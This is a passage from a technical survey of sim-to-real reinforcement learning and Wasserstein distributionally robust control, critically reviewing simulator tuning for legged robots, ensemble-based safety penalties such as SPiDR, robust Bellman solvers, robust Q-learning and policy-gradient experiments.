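Some comparisons pool the data further and use only the outcome of each trial. *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026) computes a Wasserstein distance between the numbers of goals reached in 18 simulated and 18 real trials of each policy. Two finite samples differ even when they come from the same distribution, so the analysis shuffles the labels "simulated" and "real" 100,000 times to see how large a distance chance alone produces. The gap was significant for every policy. This is a sound test of whether the outcomes differ, but the distance is measured in goals per trial and does not convert into a radius for an ambiguity set over next-state distributions.

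### Tuning a simulator to a walking robot

Pooled distances are more useful for ranking candidate simulators than for bounding their error, because a ranking score only has to fall as the simulator improves. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) scores settings of a simulator's unknown parameters by comparing its data with data from the four-legged robot Spot. The score combines the Wasserstein distance with maximum mean discrepancy, another measure of the difference between distributions, and an evolutionary search looks for the best setting. With policies trained in the tuned simulator, Spot ran at over 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the top speed of its default controller.

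*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) drops the second measure and uses averages of one-dimensional distances. The robot is the Unitree Go2, which has four legs and twelve motors. Dao and Fern pool joint positions, joint velocities and the policy's actions, scale each to lie between −1 and 1, and add the average distances for the three kinds of data. An error like the reversed wheel would show up in the velocities. The method requires neither motion capture nor matching starting states.

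They ignore correlations between joints partly because one-dimensional distances take less computation and need far fewer samples. They also argue that changes to friction or the motor model affect the distribution of each joint much more than the correlations, which depend mainly on the robot's build, its controller and its contact with the ground. This is plausible for the modifications they consider, but a simulator with a wrong contact model might produce wrong correlations, which the score doesn't measure.

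To test the method where the answer is known, they set six friction and inertia parameters in a second simulator and tried to recover them. Without noise, the Wasserstein score recovered five of the six to within 5%, while the calf friction came out at 0.116 instead of 0.1. Matching the runs step by step recovered all six almost exactly. Dao and Fern then added random torques and shifted the recordings by up to a tenth of a second, as a real robot's sensors might. The average errors in the six parameters were:

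| Standard deviation of torque noise | Pooled Wasserstein score | Step-by-step, joint data only | Step-by-step, full state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N·m | 8.0% | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| 2.5 N·m | 8.3% | 40.7% | 15.6% |
| 5 N·m | 18.7% | 86.3% | 37.8% |

A time shift makes step-by-step matching compare different moments of the stride but hardly changes the pooled distribution. With heavy noise, the pooled score therefore outperforms even a method that is given the robot's full state.

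Paired one-step matching resets the simulator to the recorded state after every step. It worked well for the six parameters but badly when the search adjusted small neural networks that correct the actions or torques. The networks learned to fit single steps from recorded states but produced unfamiliar outputs once the simulator ran freely. Policies trained in the adjusted simulator did worse than the original policy. A small one-step error on recorded data therefore may not stay small at the states the adjusted simulator reaches.

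The hardware experiments used 64 four-second runs, a little over four minutes of data, to fit a network that adds a correcting torque at each modelled joint. In one experiment, the robot had a spring attached to a hind leg and was told to walk forward at one metre per second for four seconds. With the original policy, it stopped two metres short and turned by 40 degrees. After retraining in the tuned simulator, it stopped 0.18 metres short and did not turn measurably. In another experiment, the robot walked on its hind legs, and retraining reduced its forward drift during a sideways command from 1.2 to 0.2 metres. On one turning command, however, the position error rose from about 0.03 to 0.29 metres, an increase larger than the five-centimetre accuracy of the hand measurements.

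The method failed on Digit, a humanoid robot. Dao and Fern aim for accuracy near the states that the policy visits, but the original policy fell over whenever it tried to walk backwards. The data therefore contained no backward walking, and the tuned simulator did not reproduce the fall. Dao and Fern add that the search could match recorded falls by making the simulated robot fall for an unrelated reason.

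### Closeness to a mixture of simulators

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains one policy for a humanoid robot in several physics simulators at once. If simulator i is within Δᵢ of the real kernel at every state and action, its error in return is at most γL_V Δᵢ/(1 − γ) by the value-error bound. The paper also considers mixtures, which are kernels that choose simulator i with probability wᵢ at every step, and assumes that some mixture is closer to the real kernel than any single simulator is. Its theorem concludes that this mixture has a smaller error in return than the best single simulator.

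A mixture of simulators does not average their predictions, so it may be no closer than they are to a real system that lies between them, which is the case that motivates the assumption. If one simulator lands the cart at 0, another at 0.02, and the real cart always stops at 0.01, every mixture of the two is 0.01 away. For a deterministic real system, the distance from a mixture is the weighted average of the simulators' distances, so at any given state and action the mixture is never closer than the best simulator there. Mixing can still reduce the largest error if the simulators fail in different places. When one is off by 0.02 only on the left half of the track and the other only on the right, an equal mixture is off by 0.01 everywhere.

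Even when the assumption holds, the theorem doesn't follow, because it compares upper bounds as if they were attained. Suppose the simulator that fails on the left gets only the colour of the cart wrong, while the one that fails on the right gets the cart's position wrong. The mixture has the smaller W1 error, but the first simulator predicts every return exactly and the mixture does not. The training method also differs from the theorem's mixture, because each training environment runs in one simulator throughout, while the mixture picks a simulator anew at every step. A policy generally gets different returns under the two.

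Lei and colleagues measure how well the policies track reference motions, but they do not measure W1. The policy trained in three simulators succeeded in 56.4% of attempts in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. Their headline gain of 52.8 percentage points is relative to the policy trained in the weakest single simulator, while the policy trained in the best one reached 50%. The result supports training on varied dynamics, but it does not show whether the real robot's dynamics are closer to a mixture of the simulators than to the best one.

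### Disagreement between simulators as a warning

SPiDR's safety theorem requires a penalty that covers the distance to the real kernel, but the method trains without real data. As and colleagues therefore use an ensemble. They draw n simulators with random physical parameters, have each produce one next state from the same state and action, and add up the variances of the coordinates:

v(s,a) = Var(first coordinate) + Var(second coordinate) + …

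This is the average squared distance of the n predictions from their mean. The penalty is λv(s,a) for some chosen λ.

Appendix C of the paper gives conditions under which v limits the W1 distance. Let P̄ be the average kernel over the random parameters. The main condition is that the real kernel and every simulator each have a Kullback–Leibler divergence from P̄ of at most δ. The states must also lie in a set of finite diameter B, and the average distance of the predictions from their mean must be at least some σ₀ > 0 everywhere.

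In the proof, the next states drawn independently from a simulator and the real system form a coupling, so the Wasserstein distance W1 between the two next-state distributions is at most the average distance between the two states. By the triangle inequality, this is at most the sum of each state's average distance from the ensemble's mean prediction. These two averages are unknown, but both kernels are within δ of P̄, so each can exceed the average under P̄ only by an amount that shrinks with δ. The average under P̄ is estimated from the ensemble.

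At this point the bound contains an average distance, while v is an average *squared* distance. The lower limit σ₀ connects them. If an average distance D is at least σ₀, then D ≤ D²/σ₀. For a large ensemble, the result is

max over ξ of W1(P̂_ξ, P*) ≤ 2v/σ₀ + (4B/3 + 2σ₀)δ.

The algorithm uses the first term. The second term does not depend on how much the simulators disagree, and it can be much larger. Suppose all the simulators predict the same landing point for the cart, with normal noise that has a standard deviation of one centimetre, and the real cart lands one centimetre further on with the same noise. The W1 distance is 0.01 and the divergence δ is 0.5. The first term is then about 0.025 metres and the second about 1.34 metres, on a track two metres long. If the standard deviation is one millimetre instead, δ is 50 and the second term exceeds 130 metres.

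Small ensembles add another error. The proof uses a sampling inequality for finitely many states, and its error term grows with the number of states. With the track divided into 200 cells, eight simulators and 95% confidence, one of the sampling terms alone is about 70 metres. But As and colleagues found eight simulators sufficient in their simulated tasks, so this theorem can't explain why the proxy worked there.

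The proxy fails when all the simulators make the same error. Suppose each simulated cart delivers between 90% and 110% of the commanded shift, and none of the simulators includes the slope. At the mark the command is zero, so every simulator predicts that the cart will stay still, and v is zero, but the real cart moves a centimetre. Adding more simulators of this kind, or widening the range to 50%–150%, leaves v at zero. The appendix excludes this case because the divergence is infinite and σ₀ would have to be zero, but the planner could not detect the problem from the simulated data.

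In the paper's three-state example, every simulator is identical and underestimates the probability of the costly state by ε. The variance v combines the randomness of the transitions with disagreement between simulators, and here it contains only the randomness. It equals 0.25 for the cautious action and 0.25 − ε² for the bold one, so the bold action gets a slightly smaller penalty even though it is unsafe.

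In six simulated tasks, As and colleagues check the proxy by comparing the average penalty with the difference in cost between the training simulators and a test simulator with different dynamics. The penalty was larger in every task. This is encouraging, but the comparison gives only one number per task and depends on λ. For the real robots, they first choose λ so that the penalty is about as large as the cost, then lower λ in steps while watching the real cost. They therefore use real data to check the total cost, but not the distance at each state and action.

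### Experiments that correct the model

In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) observe that methods for moving policies from simulation to reality, such as SPiDR, assume a known bound on the simulator's error. They study which real data to collect when the simulator was once accurate but the world has since changed. A typical case is a retailer who uses a simulator fitted to past sales to set orders for many shops. The simulator averages over demand, a hidden variable whose distribution drifts. Parikh and colleagues assume that this distribution moves by at most a fixed W1 distance per period, and that the way sales respond to orders at a given level of demand does not change.

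Ordinary sales data may not reveal the drift. If a shop stocks ten items and sells out, we learn that it could sell ten, but not whether it could have sold twenty. More generally, Theorem 3 states that data determine the average outcome of an action in a state only if some shop takes that action in that state. If the retailer refits each state and action separately, the model keeps the simulator's old prediction for every untried action, however often the retailer refits it. The radius of a Wasserstein ball at untried actions therefore rests on an assumption unless some known structure links them to the tried ones.

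The loss can build up quickly. In the example behind Theorem 2, the profit from an untried action grows by D per period while the shop keeps to its old order. If n periods remain when the untried action becomes the better one, switching halfway through them would earn an extra Dn/2 in each of the last n/2 periods. With D at one dollar and 100 days left, never switching costs about 2,500 dollars.

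Knowing how outcomes depend on a few unknown proportions can sometimes replace an experiment. Suppose daily demand is 5, 10 or 20 items, in unknown proportions. If a shop that stocks 10 items sells 9 on average, demand is low on 20% of days, but the split between medium and high demand remains unknown because the shop sells 10 items in both cases. If it then tries stocking 20 items and sells 13 on average, medium and high demand must each occur on 40% of days, and the shop can predict average sales at any other stock level without trying it. The condition for such predictions, given in Theorem 4, is that the responses to the tried actions and the requirement that the proportions sum to one together determine the proportions uniquely.

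In the experiments that Parikh and colleagues propose, the operator picks a sample of shops and a period in advance and assigns orders at random within them. The other shops carry on as before. Without randomisation, a retailer who tried large orders mainly where sales had been good would overestimate their effect elsewhere. The operator then updates the model by weighing the results against its previous predictions. The operator runs each experiment only if its expected cost under the current model fits a budget. The real cost can exceed that estimate by an amount that grows with the model's errors at the tested actions, which are the errors the experiment is meant to find.

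The evidence comes from a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. Experiments helped most when unsold stock was expensive, demand changed at many machines, and the existing orders hid the rise in demand. Compared with the original simulator's policy, experiments raised median profit over five speeds of change by 72%, and refitting to ordinary sales raised it by 51%. When demand had not changed, the experiments usually cost about 2% of profit. When unsold stock was cheap, no strategy gained more than about 3%. Using the simulator to choose the most promising experiments did no better than placing them at random, although it helped decide whether to experiment.

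## Numerical studies of the solution algorithms

A robust Bellman update replaces each ordinary average with a minimisation over a ball, at every state and action in every round. For the cart, with 200 cells and 21 commands, the planner solves 4,200 minimisations per round. At γ = 0.9, it needs about 60 rounds to bring the error below 0.01, or about 250,000 minimisations in all. Duality reduces each minimisation to a search for a single multiplier λ, but for every trial value of λ, a plain search compares all 200 destinations for every predicted point. With twenty trial values, that is 4,000 times the work of the ordinary average. A computer still finishes the cart problem in seconds. A problem with four coordinates and 100 cells for each has 10⁸ states, with 10⁸ destinations to compare at each state.

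On a continuous track, the dual problem has infinitely many constraints. It asks for the largest average of u₁, …, u_N, minus λε, such that

uᵢ ≤ V(y) + λ d(xᵢ, y) for every predicted point xᵢ and every position y.

A grid with spacing h keeps only finitely many of these constraints, so it may miss the worst position. For λ up to L_V, the right-hand side changes by at most 2L_V per unit of distance. The nearest grid point is at most h/2 away, so the computed minimum is at most L_V h too high. With L_V = 10 and one-centimetre cells, the error is at most 0.1 per update and 0.9 over a whole run. The value-error bound for a radius of one centimetre is also 0.9, so a grid spacing equal to the radius could cancel the ball's protection.

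### A first-order method

Grand-Clément and Kroer work with finitely many states and actions. Their Wasserstein ball is centred on N equally weighted estimates of the kernel, and the adversary has one budget for all actions in a state. For a general-purpose solver, the update at one state is a convex problem with N × A × S unknowns, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. When N, A and S are all 30, each of the 30 states has a problem with 27,000 unknowns. The theoretical amount of computation grows like (NAS)^3.5, so it increases by a factor of about 1,450 when all three numbers double.

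Solving the early updates exactly is wasteful, because the value function they use is still a rough guess. The first-order method instead treats each update as a game and takes small steps in it:

1. The planner shifts probability towards the actions that do best under the adversary's current kernels.
2. The adversary shifts each of the N kernels towards low-value next states, mainly for the actions the planner is likely to choose, and projects the result back into the ball.
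3. After repeating these two steps ℓ² times in the ℓ-th epoch, the algorithm averages the policies and kernels, giving later ones more weight, and updates the value function once.

The next epoch starts from the last policy and kernels. The final answer is a weighted average of the policies from all epochs.

The projection is the difficult step, because the adversary's budget ties all the kernels together. A single multiplier on the budget separates it into NA small projections, each costing about S log S operations. After k epochs the algorithm has taken about k³/3 steps and its error is proportional to 1/k², so the error after T steps falls like T^(−2/3). To reach accuracy x, the whole computation needs on the order of

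N A^2.5 S^3.5 log(S) log(1/x) / x^1.5

operations, compared with N^3.5 A^3.5 S^4.5 log²(1/x) for value iteration with a general solver. The method scales much better with the size of the problem but worse with accuracy. One more decimal place takes about 32 times as long.

The experiments compared the first-order method with four versions of value iteration that used the commercial solver Gurobi. They ran on a laptop and used γ = 0.8 and a target accuracy of 0.1. The test problems were machine replacement, forest management and random decision processes, and each estimated kernel mixed 95% of the true kernel with 5% of a random one. With five states, two actions and 30 kernels, all the methods took about the same time. With ten states, 30 actions and 30 kernels, the first-order method was at least twice as fast, and the speedup grew with problem size.

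On random processes with 30 states and 30 actions, the first-order method's running time rose from 1.6 seconds with N = 5 kernels to 120.2 seconds with N = 70. Time therefore rose 75-fold while N rose 14-fold, although Grand-Clément and Kroer describe the growth as linear in N. The baselines scaled better with N than the theory predicts, perhaps because Gurobi exploits the structure of the problem. To check whether it has finished, the first-order method compares the policy's worst-case cost with the lowest cost any policy could achieve against the current kernels. This check became so slow that Grand-Clément and Kroer kept the problems small.

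### Nested bisection

*Fast Bellman Updates for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of ball and gives an algorithm that solves each update almost exactly with little computation. Because the planner will pick the best action, an adversary with a shared budget has to make every good action worse. The algorithm tries a value g and computes how much budget the adversary needs to bring every action down to g. If the total is within the budget, it tries a lower g next, and otherwise a higher one.

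Suppose two actions have values 5 and 4, and an adversary with a total budget of 0.2 can lower either value by 1 for every 0.1 it uses. Lowering both values to 4 takes 0.1, while lowering both to 3 takes 0.3, which exceeds the budget. Lowering both to 3.5 takes 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2, exactly the budget, so the robust value is 3.5. The planner obtains this value by choosing each action with probability 1/2. Always choosing the better action would guarantee only 3, because the adversary could use the whole budget on it.

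A second bisection, inside the first, finds the cheapest way to bring one action down to g. Its multiplier splits the problem into N independent pieces with S unknowns each. What remains depends on the norm that measures the distance between two lists of probabilities:

| Method | Operations for one state's update, accuracy x |
|---|---|
| General solver | N^3.5 A^3.5 S^3.5 log(1/x) |
| First-order method | N A^2.5 S^2.5 log(S) / x^1.5 |
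| Nested bisection, L1 norm (sum of the changes) | S A log S + N A S log²(1/x) |
| Nested bisection, L2 norm (Euclidean distance) | N A S log(S) log²(1/x) |
| Sorting, L∞ norm (largest single change) | A S (log S + N) |

For L1, the algorithm sorts the next states by value and moves probability from the best ones to the worst. For L2, it projects a shifted vector onto the set of valid probability distributions. The L∞ ball limits each probability separately, so the probabilities don't share a budget and the algorithm doesn't need bisection.

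Yu and colleagues timed the methods on random processes with N = S = A, again with γ = 0.8:

| Task | New algorithm | Gurobi | First-order method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update, L1, size 40 | 0.51 s | 22.6 s | 29.2 s |
| One update, L2, size 50 | 7.4 s | 5.2 s | 9.2 s |
| One update, L2, size 80 | 24.6 s | 44.3 s | 31.1 s |
| One update, L∞, size 40 | 0.0008 s | 0.065 s | 0.37 s |
| Full value iteration, L1, size 30 | 116 s | 1,968 s | over 4,000 s |
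| Full value iteration, L2, size 60 | 7,224 s | 7,949 s | over 10,000 s |

The algorithms are claimed to be several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. For L1, they are 44 times as fast as Gurobi at size 40. For L2, they are less than twice as fast in every test, and Gurobi computes a single update faster at size 50.

The L∞ results need separate caution because the printed algorithm can return a distribution outside the ball. It raises the probabilities of the lowest-value states by the full radius and leaves the remaining states with none, although the ball also forbids lowering any probability by more than the radius. With predicted probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, from worst state to best, and a radius of 0.3, it gives the best state zero probability when that state should keep at least 0.2. Starting every state at its lower limit would fix this with almost no extra computation.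 The tests would not have exposed the error if they used the radius stated for the other norms, √(0.2A), because that radius is above 1 for every size tested and an L∞ ball of radius 1 already contains all distributions.

The two studies also differ on the speed of the first-order method. Scaling Grand-Clément and Kroer's 120 seconds by their own formula gives about 420 seconds for the L2 problem of size 40. Yu and colleagues stopped the method after 10,000 seconds on that problem, while Gurobi finished in 2,544 seconds. Different code and stopping rules probably explain much of the difference, so neither ranking is safe to apply to a new problem without a trial run.

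In both papers, value iteration stops at a threshold of 2γx/(1 − γ), which is 0.8 for γ = 0.8 and x = 0.1, but the fraction seems to be inverted. To guarantee a policy within x = 0.1 of the best, the value function must be within x(1 − γ)/(2γ) = 0.0125 of the solution. The L1 times in the 2023 paper imply about 14 sweeps over the states, and the stricter threshold would take about 19 more. A discount factor of 0.95 would require even more sweeps, because each would remove 5% of the error instead of 20%.

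These timings are less relevant for a simulator with continuous states, because the modeller first has to divide the states into cells, and the norms don't account for the distances between cells. With a single simulator kernel, the L1 version is a total-variation ball.

### Robust Q-learning

*Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* does use the distance between states, because its Wasserstein balls contain next-state distributions, though it too requires finitely many states. For each state s and action a, Q-learning stores an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each observed transition, ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s,a) slightly towards the observed reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

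The robust version differs in its target. Let f(y) be the reward for landing in y plus γ times the best current Q-value there. At each step, for a W1 ball, the algorithm

1. finds the λ that maximises the average of min_y [f(y) + λ d(x,y)] − λε over the predicted points x;
2. draws one next state x from the simulator;
3. moves Q(s,a) towards min_y [f(y) + λ d(x,y)] − λε for that x.

Step 1 needs the simulator's probabilities, not just samples from it. The maximum it computes is already the exact robust Bellman target, which step 3 then replaces with a noisy version. Sampling would save work only if the algorithm could find λ with less computation.

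Q converges with probability one to the optimal robust values if the learning rates for each state-action pair sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum, as with 1/(1 + n) at the n-th visit. This requires infinitely many visits to every pair. If every state keeps recurring in the simulator, the learner still has to keep trying every action in each state, for example by choosing actions at random 10% of the time.

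The theorem does not give the speed of convergence, which depends heavily on the discount factor γ when the learning rate is 1/(1 + n). In an example with a single state that leads back to itself with reward 0, each update multiplies the error by 1 − (1 − γ)/(1 + n), so after n updates the error is roughly proportional to n^(−(1 − γ)). Halving the error therefore takes about 3.5 times as many updates for γ = 0.45, the value in all the paper's examples, and about a million times as many for γ = 0.95.

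One example is the game with ten coins, except that a tie now loses the bet. The learner trained on fair coins at several radii, and each policy then played 100,000 rounds with biased ones. Profits in dollars were:

| Probability of heads | W1 distance from fair coins | Not robust | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 35,082 | 9,920 | 2,050 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 22,892 | 13,323 | 4,387 | 0 |
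| 0.3 | 2 | −1,567 | 16,491 | 11,091 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | −18,438 | 4,554 | 15,201 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4 | −31,386 | −24,728 | −8,174 | 0 |

At ε = 2 the player never bets. Whenever the coins are biased, the most profitable of the four policies is one computed with a radius well below the true distance. At a 40% chance of heads, a radius of 1 is just large enough for the ambiguity set to contain the real coins' distribution, but the policy computed with that radius earns a fifth of what the non-robust policy earns. In Yang's investment experiment too, the radius that performs best differs from the one that makes the guarantee valid.

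An inventory example compares the method with an earlier robust Q-learning algorithm based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both algorithms learned to order stock under uniformly distributed demand and were then tested on distorted demand. The Wasserstein policy, with a radius of 1, had lower costs for all but two of the distortions shown. This doesn't establish which type of ambiguity set is better for inventory problems, because results are shown for only one radius per method and the two radii measure different things.

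The example with real data predicts the next day's return on Apple stock. There are four possible predictions: a rise of more than 1%, a smaller rise, a fall of more than 1%, or a smaller fall. A correct prediction earns a reward of 1. The state consists of the categories of the last five daily returns, so there are 1,024 states. The reference probabilities came from prices between January 2010 and September 2018, and the Wasserstein ball, with a radius of 0.1, covered only the new return. Over the following months, the robust policy was right 28.72% of the time, ordinary Q-learning 23.40%, and a rule that always predicted a small fall 21.27%.

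These percentages correspond to 27, 22 and 20 correct answers out of 94. The robust policy's advantage is five days, and guessing among four categories would get 23 or 24 right on average, so the result could easily be luck. The learned policy was probably also far from the one in the theorem, because training lasted only 50,000 steps, or about 49 visits per state. With 10% random choices, an action not currently rated best is tried only about once per state.

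### Policy gradients

A table of Q-values is impractical when there are very many states or actions. Policy-gradient methods instead give the policy adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and change them in the direction that raises the return. In an ordinary decision process, the gradient of the return is the expected value of

Σ Q_t(s_t, a_t) ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t),

where π_θ(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. This formula makes actions with high values more likely. It relies on the kernel staying the same when the policy changes. In the robust problem, a new policy has a new value function, and the adversary may respond to it with a different kernel.

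Hafsi and colleagues avoid differentiating the adversary's response. Their method covers next-state balls and tasks with a fixed number of steps. The ball does not depend on the policy, so if it contains only one worst kernel, a tiny change in the policy parameters θ either leaves the adversary's choice unchanged or shifts it in a way that has a negligible effect on the value. The ordinary policy-gradient formula is then correct when evaluated under the current worst kernel with robust Q-values.

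When several kernels tie for the worst, the slope can depend on the direction. With the same three positions 0, 1 and 10, values of 0, 5 and −40, a prediction of position 1 and a radius of 0.2, the adversary can lower the average to 4 by sending either 0.2 of the mass to position 0 or 0.0222 of it to position 10. If a new policy then shifts the value of position 0 by a small amount h, the first choice gives 4 + 0.2h and the second still gives 4. The planner gains nothing when h is positive, because the adversary uses position 10, but loses 0.2 per unit when h is negative. Hafsi and colleagues prove that, in general, the slope for a small step forward is the smallest slope among the tied kernels, and the slope from the other side is the largest.

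The algorithm computes the gradient backwards from the last step, using a value network to estimate the robust values. For each state and action, duality gives λ and the destination y*(x) to which the adversary moves each predicted point x. The gradient at one step is the usual term for the current action plus the average gradient of the next value at the destinations y*(x). The second term accounts for how θ affects later actions.

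For finitely many states, the directional slopes need no extra assumptions. A linear program with one unknown for each pair of predicted state and destination finds the worst distributions. Hafsi and colleagues also give an exact ascent method that searches for a direction in which the return rises under every kernel that is worst or nearly worst. The return never falls between iterations, and the limit points are policies that no small step improves to first order, though they may not be optimal. The number of kernels to consider can grow exponentially, since ties between two distributions at each of m places give 2^m combinations.

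Continuous states require stability conditions, and a single gradient exists only if the worst choices are unique. They are unique if, for example, the ball has order above 1 and the reward plus next value is convex in the next state. The cart's value function peaks at the mark, so it does not meet the convexity condition. W1 balls are especially prone to ties because their transport cost is proportional to distance.

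In experiments on finite benchmarks, where robust dynamic programming gives the exact policies, the method came close to them. Keeping the full backward recursion was important for this accuracy. The experiments also included a continuous control task with function approximation and tests of policies under misspecified dynamics. Agreement with dynamic programming confirms that the gradients are correct on small problems, but it is weaker evidence for large continuous problems, where the search for y*(x) is itself approximate.

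## Control experiments in simulation and on robots

The state of a simulated walking robot has a dozen or more continuous coordinates, too many for exact robust Bellman updates. Researchers therefore train neural networks by trial and error and replace the Wasserstein ball with a substitute that a learning algorithm can handle. How much we can learn about Wasserstein robustness from the networks' scores depends on the substitute.

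### An adversary that changes the simulator's settings

Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, let the adversary change the simulator's physical settings φ, such as the density of a robot's torso or the friction of the floor. They had first let the adversary change a neural network model of the dynamics, but the worst-case models it found were physically impossible. In one task, a pole's angle changed while its angular speed was zero.

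Their limit applies to an average. They collect states and actions by running a policy that acts at random, and require the average squared W2 distance from the reference simulator to be at most ε. Near the reference settings φ₀, they approximate this condition by

½ (φ − φ₀)ᵀ H (φ − φ₀) ≤ ε,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average squared distance at φ₀. They estimate H once, by trying random changes of φ. The permitted settings form an ellipsoid that is narrow in directions where a small change of φ moves the next state a long way. For the cart on its track, let φ be the distance that the slope adds to each step. The squared distance is then φ² everywhere, the approximation is exact, and ε = 0.0001 square metres permits a push of up to one centimetre in either direction.

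Training alternates between the adversary and the policy. The adversary takes gradient steps towards settings that lower the return, and then ordinary reinforcement learning improves the policy under those settings.

This adversary has to pick one φ for the whole run, so it cannot push the cart away from the mark on both sides. This removes the pessimism of rectangular sets, but it also rules out the Bellman recursion that finds the true worst case. A gradient search can stop at bad settings that are not the worst, so the return it finds is not guaranteed to be the minimum. The averaging also uses states reached by random actions, whereas the occupancy-weighted value-error bound requires the states that the trained policy visits. A one-legged robot that acts at random soon falls over, so the average mostly covers the states of a falling robot.

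Abdullah and colleagues tested their method on four standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In cart-pole, a cart balances a pole, and the tests varied the pole's length from 0.3 to 3. In Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, robots with one or two legs have to move forward, and the tests varied torso density, floor friction or both. The researchers compared their method with two ordinary algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and two robust ones. One robust algorithm trains an opponent that applies forces to the robot, and the other sometimes replaces the policy's action with a harmful one. Each score is an undiscounted return averaged over 20 runs of up to 1,000 steps.

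Abdullah and colleagues report that the Wasserstein policy did best in all these comparisons. On cart-pole, its margin over ordinary training was limited because PPO and TRPO also kept a return of 1,000 over a broad range of pole lengths. On Hopper and Walker2D, the robust policy gave up some return for a wider range, and a larger ε widened the range further. The theory predicts both effects, since protection against more kernels can only lower the robust value.

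The largest test used 1,000 systems that differed in all 11 settings of Hopper or all 21 of HalfCheetah:

| Robot | PPO | Adversary changed two settings in training | Adversary changed all settings in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | mostly around 1,000 | mostly around 3,000 | mostly around 3,000, with higher returns overall |
| HalfCheetah | spread almost evenly | mostly around 4,500 | mostly around 4,500, with higher returns overall |

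PPO was trained on a single system, so its poor performance on 1,000 others is unsurprising. A policy trained on many randomly drawn simulators would be a more informative comparison. Abdullah and colleagues argue that random sampling becomes impractical once more than a few simulator settings vary. They wanted to compare their method with EPOpt, a 2017 algorithm that samples simulators and trains on the worst runs, but found no code for it and did not write their own. They also acknowledge that their gradient estimates rely on random samples of the settings. The experiment therefore shows that training on varied dynamics helps, but not that a Wasserstein limit helps more than random variation would.

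Some of the cart-pole tests deliberately used pole lengths outside the permitted set. No theorem covers those systems, so good scores on them are evidence of how well the policy generalises but do not support the guarantee.

### Shifting the next state

The actor-critic method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* follows the dual formula more closely. It draws a next state from the simulator, moves it towards a nearby state with a higher predicted cost, penalizes the distance with weight λ, and trains a value network and a policy network on the result.

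The only task is cart-pole, with two actions, pushing left or right. The baseline is the same kind of actor-critic without the shift. Both policies were trained under the default settings, then tested 100 times at each changed setting and scored by the number of steps before the pole fell. They did equally well with forces near the default of 10, and the robust policy kept the pole up longer with forces around 100. Both policies failed when the pole's mass rose above 1.25, from a default of 0.1. The paper concludes that pole mass is probably a poor parameter for showing changes in the dynamics, but a robust policy should be able to handle a change like a heavier pole. The 100 tests all use the same two trained policies, so they don't measure the variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning.

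The experiment's setting corresponds to a W2 radius of √6 ≈ 2.45, which is hard to take literally. The metric adds up metres, radians and velocities without weights, and in the standard version of the task a run ends when the pole tilts by 12 degrees, or 0.21 radians. At every state, a ball of radius 2.45 therefore contains a distribution under which the run ends at the next step, so the exact robust value is the same for every policy.

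The algorithm still learned something useful because it does not solve that problem exactly. It starts each search from a shift of length 3 in a direction chosen by hand for this task, which changes the pole's angular velocity by 2.9 radians per second, compared with about 0.3 for one push at the default force. The experiment is better described as training with large velocity disturbances than as a test of a Wasserstein ball.

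### A penalty inside the planner

*DR-PETS* (Jesawada, Acernese and colleagues, 2025) adds a robustness penalty to the planner PETS. PETS fits several neural networks to recorded transitions. At each step it samples many action sequences, simulates them with the networks, gradually shifts its sampling toward the best ones, and carries out the first action of the best sequence.

The Wasserstein ball in DR-PETS surrounds a distribution over kernels, with equal weight on each of B networks. Let J_b be the return that network b predicts for an action sequence. For a W2 ball of radius ε, the planner maximises

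average of J_b − ε √( average of ‖∇J_b‖² ),

where ∇J_b measures how strongly the predicted return reacts to small changes in the model. Subtracting one Lipschitz constant everywhere cannot change a plan, as the theory of regularisation showed, but this penalty differs between action sequences and so can favour a less sensitive one.

The derivation replaces the return with its linear approximation, so the true worst-case return can be lower than the formula's result, although Jesawada and colleagues say that the method certifies robustness. Suppose the predicted return is −(m − 1)² for a pendulum of mass m, and the fitted model has m = 1. The gradient at m = 1 is zero, so the penalty is also zero, but an error of 0.5 in the mass lowers the return by 0.25.

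They compared PETS and DR-PETS on two tasks, with five networks trained for 100 episodes on the nominal system and 50 simulations at each changed setting:

| Task | Nominal system | Range in the tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | mass 1 kg | 0.5 to 1.5 kg | "marginal" difference, DR-PETS slightly higher above 1 kg |
| Cart-pole | pole 0.5 m long | 0.2 to 0.8 m | both drop sharply beyond 0.6 m, DR-PETS more slowly |

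The shaded bands in the plots show half a standard error. A 95% interval would be about four times as wide, so a visible gap between the bands can still be due to chance. The slower decline on cart-pole is the best evidence for the penalty, but it covers only one parameter of one simulated task.

### SPiDR in six simulated tasks

SPiDR has the most extensive experiments of the methods here and the only ones on hardware. It trains on randomised simulators and adds λ times the simulators' disagreement to the cost. As and colleagues tested it on six simulated tasks, training five policies from different random seeds for each. The training simulators varied some settings, such as motor strength, while the test simulators also differed in ways that never occurred in training:

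| Task | What the cost penalises | What changes only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | cart too far along its rail | pole length |
| Two-legged walker | joints moving too fast | torso length |
| Running quadruped | joints near their limits | torso density, friction, one motor's strength |
| Walking humanoid | joints near their limits | friction, knee motor strength |
| Point robot with obstacles | collisions, entering hazard zones | damping, mass |
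| Race car | hitting obstacles, leaving the arena | tyre forces, motor dynamics |

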